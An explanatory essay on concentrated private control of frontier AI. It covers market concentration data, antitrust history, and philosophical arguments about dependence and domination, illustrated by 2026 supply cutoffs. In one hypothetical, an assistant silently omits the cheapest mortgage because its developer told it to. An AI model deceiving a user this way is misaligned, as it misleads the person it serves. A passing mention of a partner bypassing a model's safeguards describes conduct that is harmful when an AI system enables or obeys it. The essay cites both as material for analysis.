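# Objections to concentrated private control of frontier AI that do not rest on price or efficiency

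## Concentration in frontier AI and the efficiency standard

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026, these are large models, trained on enormous amounts of text and code, that can write software, solve hard mathematics problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Private companies build them. The American firms OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) lead, followed by Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

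Most complaints about concentrated private control of frontier AI concern what buyers get, such as high prices, worse products and slower innovation. Other objections would still apply if the products were cheap, good and safe. They concern the control itself, and they draw on political philosophy and an older strand of American competition law. Judging them requires knowing how few companies control frontier AI and what the usual legal test for harmful concentration leaves out.

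### Three measures of concentration

Concentration means that a few holders control a capability. For frontier AI, the number of holders depends a good deal on whether one counts technical leads, sales or inputs.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from over 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. The leading company changed less often than the leading model, because developers often overtake themselves, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro then replaced GPT-5. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter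 rule would lengthen some of the leads.

The turnover continued through the autumn. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The order also depends on the test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Astra ahead of the older Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on programming, 164 to 167. On a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, rather than Astra, at the top, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

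No single model stays on top for long, but the companies that make the top models change much less often. In Epoch's table of scores, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic set every record between August 2025 and June 2026.

Outsiders do catch up, with a delay. Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them without permission. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put their lag at about 4.4 months, close to Epoch's estimate of four. A more recent count gives a slightly shorter lag for the leading open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary ones had already achieved. On 3 December, he had Kimi K3.1 Pro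 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The gap is wider in some fields, including cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model level with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

Sales are harder to interpret. The best figures to hand come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the marketplace's top ten in August 2026, measured by tokens (the word fragments the industry uses to measure usage). Yet closed providers took 96% of the marketplace's model revenue between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation count cited by Tom's Hardware. The two figures are about a year apart, so some of the contrast may reflect real change. But open-weight models are also far cheaper to use, so they can have most of the traffic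 and little of the revenue. OpenRouter is also an unusual sample, because its customers are developers who shop around between models and its data exclude household ChatGPT subscriptions.

Frontier AI is most concentrated in its inputs. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A question typed into ChatGPT in 2024 passed through all four. The application used the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, a few firms dominated important parts of chip production, and three (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) dominated the cloud.

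Capital has followed the same few companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the spending plans that four of them gave investors for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
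| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

These are company-wide totals that include some spending outside AI, though most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and data centres, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. The same summary puts SpaceX's planned investment in 2026 at $88.1 billion. Capacity is short despite this spending. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

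Of the three companies at the front of the capability rankings, only Google is also one of the four big spenders. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, so the firms that hold the best models and the firms that hold the inputs only partly overlap. Skilled research staff are also a scarce input, but companies hold them less securely than they hold chips, because a researcher can resign and take a good deal of know-how to a competitor.

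The short lag of open-weight models also has to be weighed against the hardware needed to run them. Kimi K3, one of the strongest, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration Mozilla lists for serving it needs 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware noted that, on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Permission to run a model is worth less without the hardware, so for most users "open" in practice means choosing among several companies that can afford it.

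People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether frontier AI is competitive or an oligopoly, because one side can cite seven-week leads and the other can cite concentration in cloud computing.

### The consumer welfare standard

For about four decades, American courts have judged restraints on competition mainly by their effect on buyers. Under the consumer welfare standard, a business practice harms competition only if it leaves buyers worse off in price, quality, output or innovation. Hovenkamp, in *Economics or Populism?*, a recent defence of the approach, calls it a principle and not a standard, because judges use it as a guide to hard cases. The quantity behind it is consumer surplus, which for each buyer is

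consumer surplus = valuation − price

where the valuation is the most that the buyer would willingly pay. Someone who does not buy has a surplus of zero. Consumer welfare is the sum over all consumers in the market.

Suppose three people value an AI assistant at $50, $30 and $15 a month, and several suppliers sell it for $20. The largest supplier then signs a deal with the cloud companies that shuts out its competitors.

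| Situation | Price | Surplus of the three people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | $20 | $30, $10, $0 | $40 |
| Exclusive deal, same product | $35 | $15, $0, $0 | $15 |
| Exclusive deal, product worth $10 more to each | $25 | $35, $15, $0 | $50 |
| One supplier, same product, very low price | $5 | $45, $25, $10 | $80 |

In the second row the deal costs consumers $25. One of them pays more, and another gives up the product although she would have paid the old price. In the third row the deal also raises the price, but it improves the product by more than enough to compensate, and under the standard that would be a reason to allow the deal. Courts rarely make this calculation. They look for signs such as a rise in price or a fall in output, and use economic theory to decide whether those signs are reliable in the case before them.

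The standard is narrower than critics often assume. It does not require courts to maximise anything. A firm that simply raises its own price lowers consumer welfare but breaks no antitrust law, because it has not restrained anyone from competing. Holding a monopoly is also lawful if there is no anticompetitive conduct, as the Supreme Court said in its 2004 *Trinko* decision. Despite the word "consumer", courts consider harm to a firm's suppliers or workers when the complaint is about how the firm buys.

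The standard's omissions are deliberate. Hovenkamp gives the example of an eccentric billionaire who uses his fortune to meddle in politics. Breaking up his companies might benefit society, but the standard does not count that benefit because, in Hovenkamp's view, antitrust should police competition and leave politics to other laws.

### From Sherman to the New Brandeis movement

Antitrust's founders objected to more than high prices. In an 1890 speech for the statute that now carries his name, Senator John Sherman complained that the trusts (the large industrial combinations of the day) could set prices as they liked. In the same speech, he called their concentrated power "a kingly prerogative, inconsistent with our form of government", and compared an autocrat of trade to an emperor.

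Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who advised President Wilson and joined the Supreme Court in 1916, made the political argument more forcefully. He thought that very large companies endangered self-government even when they were efficient (he often doubted that they were), and that people who spent their working lives under an employer's absolute rule would make poor citizens of a republic.

The high point came in 1945, when Judge Learned Hand ruled against the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa), which made over 90% of the country's new aluminium ingot. Hand held that the Sherman Act had wider purposes than preventing excessive prices or profits, so a monopolist was not excused by having taken only a fair profit. He added that Congress might prefer a system of many small producers for its social and moral effects, whatever it cost.

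From the 1950s on, lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago attacked that reading. They argued that courts had been protecting small firms at the expense of buyers, and that aims like Hand's gave judges no test to apply. Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) made "consumer welfare" the school's slogan, and the Supreme Court took up the phrase the following year. The economic view soon spread beyond conservatives, and many who want much tougher enforcement now accept it. Hovenkamp, one of them, rejects the Chicago idea that markets will usually cure monopoly by themselves but keeps the focus on buyers.

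The question reopened in the late 2010s. In a 2017 article, Lina Khan, then a law student, argued that the consumer welfare approach failed to capture the power Amazon was gaining through low prices. The law professors Tim Wu and Zephyr Teachout wrote books in the same spirit. Supporters call this the New Brandeis movement. President Biden appointed several of its members to senior posts, including Khan as chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Some conservatives reached similar conclusions, mostly out of anger at technology platforms' control over public speech. Senator Josh Hawley's *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021) looks back to the trust-busters much as Khan does.

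Hovenkamp thinks the movement's political aims are too vague for a court to apply, its remedies are costly, and its evidence on size and political influence is weak. Much of this argument is about what antitrust law should do. He also writes that safeguarding democracy is far more important than protecting competition. A person could accept everything he says about what antitrust judges should do and still object to private control of frontier AI, and look to another law, or to something other than law, for an answer.

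### The benevolent supplier case

Real disputes about AI companies mix the two kinds of complaint. Narechania and Sitaraman, for example, list high prices and firms favouring their own products alongside inequality and damage to democracy. To separate the two kinds, suppose that one firm controls the best AI, charges little, serves everyone well and means no harm. This is the last row of the table above, where consumer surplus is highest and there is only one supplier.

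If something still seems wrong with that situation, the objection to concentration does not rest on efficiency. Otherwise, the objection was about price, quality or bad intentions.

An objection passes the test if it would survive a guarantee that prices stay low. "The firm might raise its prices later" fails, because it is a worry about future prices. The efficiency standard can partly capture an objection that passes. A customer who dislikes relying on a single company will value its product less, so her consumer surplus will fall. But the standard counts only what buyers would pay to avoid the thing they dislike, which depends on how much money they have, and it gives no weight to anyone who is not a customer, however much the firm's decisions affect them.

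No actual company fits the description. Even the market leaders have close rivals, and critics dispute both their motives and their safety. The case is useful because, like a physicist's frictionless plane, it leaves out complications. Whether a verdict about it also holds for a market with three leading firms is a separate question.

Four complaints could still apply in the benevolent supplier case. The first, dependence, is that people come to need something important that the firm controls and that they would find very hard to replace. The second, domination, is that the firm has the power to interfere in people's choices and they do not control that power, whether or not the firm ever uses it. The third is that the firm sets and enforces rules for what many other people can do, although no public body has given it the right to do so. The fourth is that the firm's economic position gives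 it far more say in democratic decisions than an ordinary citizen has.

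## Dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace

The complaint about dependence applies only when a thing is important, someone else controls it, and it is hard to replace. A farmer who needs rain is not dependent in this sense, because nobody controls the rain. Neither is a household that can buy its bread from another baker, or a collector who badly wants a painting that only one dealer has but can manage without it.

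The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the link between dependence and power in a 1962 article, *Power-Dependence Relations*. In his account, A's dependence on B grows with how much A cares about the goals that B can help or hinder, and shrinks as A finds it easier to reach them without B. Emerson then treated power as the same thing seen from the other side:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

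B has this power even if B never uses it. Suppliers need customers too, so the relationship is lopsided only if one side needs the other more. Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*). Losing one of them would hardly affect the company, but that customer might be in serious trouble without Anthropic.

Emerson also described four ways to make such a relationship more equal. The weaker side can learn to want the thing less, find another source, join forces with others in the same position, or make itself more valuable to the stronger side. For a company that uses AI, that would mean keeping people doing some of the work, having a second supplier ready, bargaining jointly with other customers, or becoming a customer that the supplier needs to keep.

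### What it costs to leave

The exit cost is what a user loses by leaving one supplier for the next best option:

exit cost = cost of switching + (value of current supplier − value of best alternative)

Suppose an insurer has built its claims handling on one firm's model. Rebuilding the system on a rival model would cost $400,000, and the rival would be worth $200,000 less to the insurer over the next three years, after subtracting each supplier's price. The exit cost is therefore $600,000, and the current supplier can worsen its terms by up to that amount over the three years before the insurer would be better off leaving.

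Price is only one of those terms. A supplier can also change what it allows customers to do with the model, or what it does with their data. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The change harmed its relations with customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

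Heavy use does not make a customer dependent. The insurer appears below with two other invented customers:

| Customer | Requests a month | Cost of switching | Value lost with the rival | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation website | 50 million | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Insurer | 200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Hospital | 3,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

The hospital uses the model least but would find it harder to replace than the website, which uses it most. The hospital would have to repeat months of safety checks before it could trust another model, while the website could switch easily because any good model will do.

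These figures hold only if the supplier keeps serving the customer during the move. If the supplier stops overnight and rebuilding takes four months, the insurer also loses claims handling for that time, so a long notice period can be worth more to a customer than a discount.

Dependence also differs from domination, which means being subject to power that someone else can use as they like. A town's residents may depend entirely on its water company, but the company has little such power if the law fixes the price and forbids it to cut anyone off without good cause. A police officer who may search anyone on a whim has a great deal of it, even over people who need nothing from him. Whether such power is wrong when nobody uses it is a question about domination.

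### The spring and the water hole

Applied to the benevolent supplier case, the argument from dependence has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People come to need frontier AI for things that matter a great deal to them.
2. One firm controls it, and they could replace it only at great cost.
3. It is objectionable for people to have so much at stake in decisions that they have no part in making, even if the supplier treats them well.
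4. So the firm's control is objectionable, however low its prices.

The first two premises are factual and the third is moral. Two of the best-known twentieth-century defenders of markets accepted a version of the third, though a defender of markets might be expected to reject it, since any successful firm has customers who would miss that firm.

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a seller who asks a very high price, as a famous painter might for a portrait, does not normally coerce anyone. He made an exception for the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle there assuming they will always be able to buy water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because a second spring dries up, they must do whatever the owner of the remaining one demands if they are to survive. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion. On his account, a monopolist has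 coercive power when it can withhold something indispensable to people's survival or to what they most value. He thought the best safeguard was probably a rule that the monopolist treat all customers alike.

The philosopher Robert Nozick derived a similar limit from property rights. Adapting a condition from John Locke, he argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that taking something into private ownership must not leave other people worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. Nobody may therefore take over the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. Someone whose water hole is the only one left because the others dried up did nothing wrong, but his property right no longer lets him charge what he likes either.

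Nozick contrasted the owner of the water hole with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ingredients anyone can get and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The patients who go without are no worse off than if he had never made the drug, so Nozick's condition does not restrict him. An AI company can make much the same argument, because its model would not exist if the company had not built it. The argument is weaker where the ingredients are scarce. If a few companies buy most of the advanced chips, others become less able to build their own models, and the position of those few companies becomes more like that of the water hole's owner.

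Hayek's test is whether people can do without a thing, regardless of who made it, and at present nearly everyone can do without any particular AI model. His story fits AI best in how the settlers got into trouble, by building their lives around the oasis while there was still a second source of water. Companies and hospitals are now building on AI models while several firms compete to supply them, and undoing that work will be expensive if the alternatives later disappear.

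Neither author gives much reason to object to milder dependence. Hayek says that a monopolist who cannot withhold something indispensable does not coerce, however unpleasant the terms. He would regard the insurer's $600,000 as an ordinary business risk. The third premise is therefore well supported when people's lives or livelihoods are at stake, but much less so when a company faces an expensive software project.

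### Two withdrawals in 2026

Many AI companies sell access to their models and also sell applications that compete with their customers' products. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes how exposed this leaves start-ups. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, built their products around AI from the beginning, and nearly all of these relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for the underlying model. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival was about to buy.

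Much of the Brookings argument concerns innovation and product quality, which the consumer welfare standard already covers. A benevolent supplier would presumably not cut off a customer to protect its own product, but it may still do so because it no longer trusts the customer, which is the reason OpenAI gave for leaving Cursor.

Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the shutoff date, and would not provide future models such as Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under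 oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor's contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in withdrawing, since its competing tool, Codex, would gain according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra. OpenAI got stronger protections over how others may use its models and outputs.

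Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic, though he had some reason to play down the figure. Developers could also have reached the same models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. SpaceX's own strong model, Grok 4.5, was already running in Cursor.

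OpenAI may have needed the deal too. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. Neither company has confirmed this. If the guesses are right, each side had something the other wanted, which is Emerson's condition for a balanced relationship. A start-up with ten employees and no model of its own would have had far less to bargain with.

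The other withdrawal came without notice. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5, a version for the public with extra safeguards. On the afternoon of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

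A partner company had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which worried the government but which Anthropic considered minor. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). On 27 June Anthropic announced that some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with additional filters (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*).

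The order caused alarm in Europe. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about their dependence on American technology "but never really felt" it. The European Commission warned that such measures must not discriminate, The Decoder reported. Researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own models or secure access to American ones by contract. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the suspension the arrival of the long-feared "kill switch", the power to turn off a service remotely. It adds that running American services in French data centres would not remove the risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the opposing view that this was probably a security problem and certainly not Europe's kill switch.

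The practical damage was smaller than the reaction suggests. The two models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have built much on them. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, and Americans lost access along with everyone else. For most users, the loss meant using the next best model instead of Fable 5 for 19 days.

The episode is better evidence about who controls the supply. Anthropic objected to the order, apologised to its customers and wanted to restore access as soon as it could. A promise of low prices and good intentions would not have helped a customer in Lyon, because the decision was not Anthropic's to make. Anyone who depends on a company also depends on any government that can give that company orders. A second American supplier offers limited protection, since the same government can give orders to both. In the same month, the American government asked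 OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI complied.

Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that many European companies still choose American suppliers. In a survey by the cloud vendor CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, 43% put cost and performance above national control. That may be a sensible choice for each company, especially as Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, trails the American leaders. But each contract that goes to an American firm leaves European developers with less money to catch up, which keeps it hard for everyone else to switch.

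### How easily customers can switch

A sceptic can point out that the top-ranked models have short leads and that open-weight models lag only briefly behind them. If the next best model is nearly as good, a customer loses little by switching to it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, so a hospital could keep one in reserve, on its own or rented machines, to limit how much any supplier could demand. For a customer like the translation website, this seems to answer the objection.

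For customers like the insurer, most of the cost of leaving is the work of switching. Companies adapt their instructions, tests and databases to how one model behaves. IDC expects models and the software around them to become more tightly integrated, at least in coding tools. But coding models are now good at this sort of rewriting, so the $400,000 bill may shrink. Checking that the new system can be trusted is harder to automate, and in medicine or insurance that may be the larger part of the work.

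Stored data can also make a supplier hard to leave. Past conversations are easy to export as text, but a company that has paid to customise a closed model usually cannot take the customised version with it. Under European law, cloud customers have been able since September 2025 to leave on two months' notice and move their data and software within 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). But nobody has yet ruled on whether this covers access to an AI model, and the rules do not protect customers whose supplier drops them.

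AI agents, which carry out tasks such as paying invoices or booking travel on a user's behalf, may be the hardest to replace. An agent that has run someone's accounts for two years has her passwords, her permissions and a long record of how she likes things done. Her bank may have approved that agent and no other. She may also have forgotten how to do the work herself, though that makes her dependent on agents in general rather than on one company. How closely she is tied to one company will depend largely on whether she can transfer the permissions and records to another company's agent.

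These estimates all concern one customer leaving while the others stay. If a leading supplier stopped serving everyone at once, hundreds of thousands of businesses would turn to its rivals in the same week. Computing capacity was already short in October 2026, so the rivals could not take them all. Each customer would then face a higher exit cost than it had calculated, because its plan relied on capacity that the others also planned to use.

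## Domination: power that its holder may use at will

A customer who would lose a great deal by changing suppliers has reason to worry about what her supplier might do. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think she has grounds for complaint even if the supplier is benevolent, because it could still treat her badly if it chose to, and she has no say in whether it does.

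Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, has done the most to develop this idea. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not living under a power to interfere that one does not control.

### The kind master

In ancient Rome a slave belonged to a *dominus*, or master, and the Romans called the relationship *dominatio*. A slave with a kind master might do as he pleased for years without a beating or even an order, but the Romans did not call him free, because he could do so only while his master allowed it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, finds the same relationship wherever the law gives a husband powers that his wife lacks, or lets an employer fire staff at will. The relationship exists even if the husband or employer is indulgent and would rather not have the power.

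Pettit develops this view from two rival accounts of freedom. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison, and concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including doors that the person has no wish to use. Pettit agrees and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close the doors at will, because people who walk through would then do so by his permission.

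On Berlin's account, a prisoner could not become free by changing his wishes, but he could by flattering the guard until the guard opened the doors. Pettit thinks it absurd that flattery could make him free, as Moen explains in *The Republican Dilemma* (2020), a doctoral thesis on the dispute.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent, which may be a person or a company, interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it can interfere at will, which for Pettit means with "little or no difficulty or danger".

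The kind master dominates without interfering, but a person can also interfere without dominating. In Pettit's example, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her not to return it for 24 hours, whatever he says in the meantime. When he begs for the key that evening and she refuses, she takes away an option he now wants, but she is following his instructions.

Power over trivial choices matters little. Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking their minds, associating with others, changing jobs and managing their own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. That reason has to come from the other party's power to interfere, so a slave who fears nobody is still unfree, and someone may be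 free despite being timid enough to fear everyone without cause.

### When power counts as controlled

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called the objectionable kind of power arbitrary. Some readers took him to mean that only wrongful interference makes people unfree, because in ordinary English an arbitrary decision is an unreasonable one. Pettit now distinguishes an arbitrary power to interfere from a power to interfere arbitrarily. He objects to the arbitrary power, and by "arbitrary" he means only that nothing checks it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he preferred the word "uncontrolled".

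The change from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" matters for the benevolent supplier. Its decisions are considerate and sensible, so they are never arbitrary in the ordinary sense, but its power is still uncontrolled because nobody else can make it decide that way.

On Pettit's account, power over a person can count as controlled in either of two ways:

- She directs it. The holder may interfere only on terms that she has set and can change, like the friend with the key.
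- She can count on a check. If the holder interfered against her will, the law or other people would make it pay a price high enough that it cannot interfere simply because it wants to.

A check on power does not have to be perfect. Pettit accepts that some offenders escape punishment, and that fear of disgrace will sometimes restrain people in place of a law. But the check cannot depend on the power holder's continuing consent, because the holder could then remove it at will.

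Governments need a different arrangement, since no citizen can direct the state as the drinker directs his friend. Pettit asks that citizens share control equally, through rules that limit officials in advance, ways to challenge their decisions, and elections or accountable appointments. Someone who then loses an argument about a law can attribute the loss to bad luck rather than to a will that is hostile or indifferent to her. Moen suspects that calling a government's power "controlled" is a moral judgement presented as a fact, because a citizen has far less control over her government than the drinker has over his friend. This is a serious problem for Pettit's theory of the state, but less of one for his criticism of private companies, because customers usually lack even the citizen's small share of control.

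### The argument applied to AI

Applied to a leading AI company, the argument has four premises.

1. The company can withdraw, alter or steer its service at will.
2. This power bears on choices that matter to people.
3. The people affected do not control it.
4. Uncontrolled power over such choices is objectionable even if its holder never uses it.
5. So the company's position is objectionable, however well it behaves.

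Two recent authors have argued this way. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) is mainly about the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts, and its evidence bears mostly on the first premise. Jonne Maas, a philosopher of technology who wrote her dissertation at Delft, is more useful on the second and third premises. Both take the fourth from Pettit.

Hamilton's closest example to frontier AI is a minor case in which Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. Few people will regret OpenAI's decision, and Hamilton allows that it may have been reasonable, but a company had decided on its own what kind of candidate could stand.

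As evidence that companies can steer users, Hamilton cites an experiment on Facebook's News Feed. When researchers made the posts that people saw more positive or more negative, those people's own posts changed in the same direction. He admits that recent research has dispelled some of the fear that algorithms radicalise users, but replies that the power to influence people compromises their freedom even if nobody uses it. That reply assumes the power exists. If an algorithm cannot change what people believe, its owner has no power over their beliefs, used or unused. The first premise therefore needs evidence of what companies could do if they tried, which Pettit's theory cannot supply.

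Pettit also requires the holder to know about the power. If a model has a political bias that nobody at the company has noticed, users may suffer from it, but the company cannot yet use it on them. It can do so once its staff discover the bias and learn how to adjust it.

### Whether refusing to serve someone is interference

The first premise also faces a conceptual objection. A company that stops selling to someone has stopped doing something for her, but it has not locked her up or taken her property. Kolodny (2025) gives a similar example in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, though to make a different point. In a society without taxis, some drivers give lifts to hitchhikers. A driver who refuses to stop may be prejudiced, but he does not seem to interfere with the hitchhiker's choice. An AI company could likewise argue that it does not interfere with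 a customer's choice when it refuses to sell to her.

One reply uses Pettit's example of the employer. An employer who fires a worker is, in one sense, only refusing to keep buying her labour. But if he would fire her for her political opinions, he has replaced her option of speaking with that of speaking and losing her job. A supplier that would cut off its critics has the same kind of power over what its customers say.

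The company might answer that it is making an offer, not a threat, and Pettit holds that an offer people can refuse adds an option without taking any away. But "we will serve you as long as you stay quiet" is an offer only when compared with a world in which the service never existed, and it is a threat when compared with the existing situation of a clinic that has run its records on the service for three years.

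Kolodny uses entitlements to choose the starting point. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks interfering with someone means either invading her body or property or leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to. The clinic may be entitled to the service under its contract, or morally entitled to it if the clinic cannot do without it, like the people who depend on the spring in Hayek's oasis. Someone who occasionally uses a free chatbot probably has neither entitlement, so on this view withdrawing it does not interfere with her.

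Steering differs from withdrawal because misrepresenting someone's options counts as interference whether or not she was entitled to advice. Suppose an assistant compares mortgages for a user and leaves out the cheapest one without telling her, because its developer has told it to. She had no right to the assistant, but she still chose a mortgage under a false impression. The first premise is therefore easier to defend for steering than for withdrawal, although disputes about dependence have mostly concerned withdrawal.

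It is also unclear whether software can dominate anyone. Hamilton discusses two philosophers, Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that automated decisions could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will or moods of its own. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens need equal influence over the people in charge of it, or the algorithm may just carry out its makers' wishes. A model's lack of a will does not protect users if the developer can change how the model behaves.

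### Which choices are at stake

Many of the examples in this literature are trivial. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that ring advertisements on a shared screen won't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour to avoid what an algorithm might do, as a slave might around his master. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and shopping for a ring in private is not a basic liberty.

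Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, starts from the point that people need healthcare, finance, courts and public administration to use their basic liberties at all. Someone who is refused treatment, for instance, may become too ill to work and so lose the freedom to choose a job. As these sectors come to rely on AI systems, the people who build and run the systems gain power over those liberties too.

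This supports the second premise for AI in hospitals and benefit offices, but not for everything people do with a chatbot. The power that Maas describes is also divided between the company that develops a model and the organisation that uses it. A hospital chooses which model to buy, decides what the model may do, and can have a doctor overrule it. The developer is one step further from the patient, but a change to its model could reach the patients of hundreds of hospitals on the same day. These patients have no contract with the developer, and most will not know its name.

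Pettit says that the basic liberties vary with a society's technology and culture. Being cut off from the telephone mattered far more in 1990 than in 1890. For now, drafting letters with a frontier model is a convenience. But if employers, courts and tax offices came to expect work that people could produce only with such a model, access would be part of the freedom to work or to defend oneself in court, and the second premise would apply to nearly everyone.

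### Promises that the holder can withdraw

Customers can sue AI companies for breach of contract, and the companies can be liable for fraud. These are checks in Pettit's sense, so the third premise is false as a claim about everything an AI company might do. It is more plausible as a claim about decisions the law leaves to the company, such as when to retire a model, which lawful requests a model should refuse, and how it should discuss a contested subject.

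Companies often limit these decisions themselves, by publishing principles or consulting the public. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, explains why this may leave the balance of power unchanged. Suppose a developer invites patients to help design a medical system, but can exclude any of them at any time and decide which of their suggestions to use. The patients have a say only as long as the developer allows it. Maas compares the developer to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects have no guarantee that he will keep treating them well. In her shorter paper, Maas adds that explanations are not enough either. A dictator could tell his subjects exactly when and why he will interfere with them, but that would not make them any more able to stop him.

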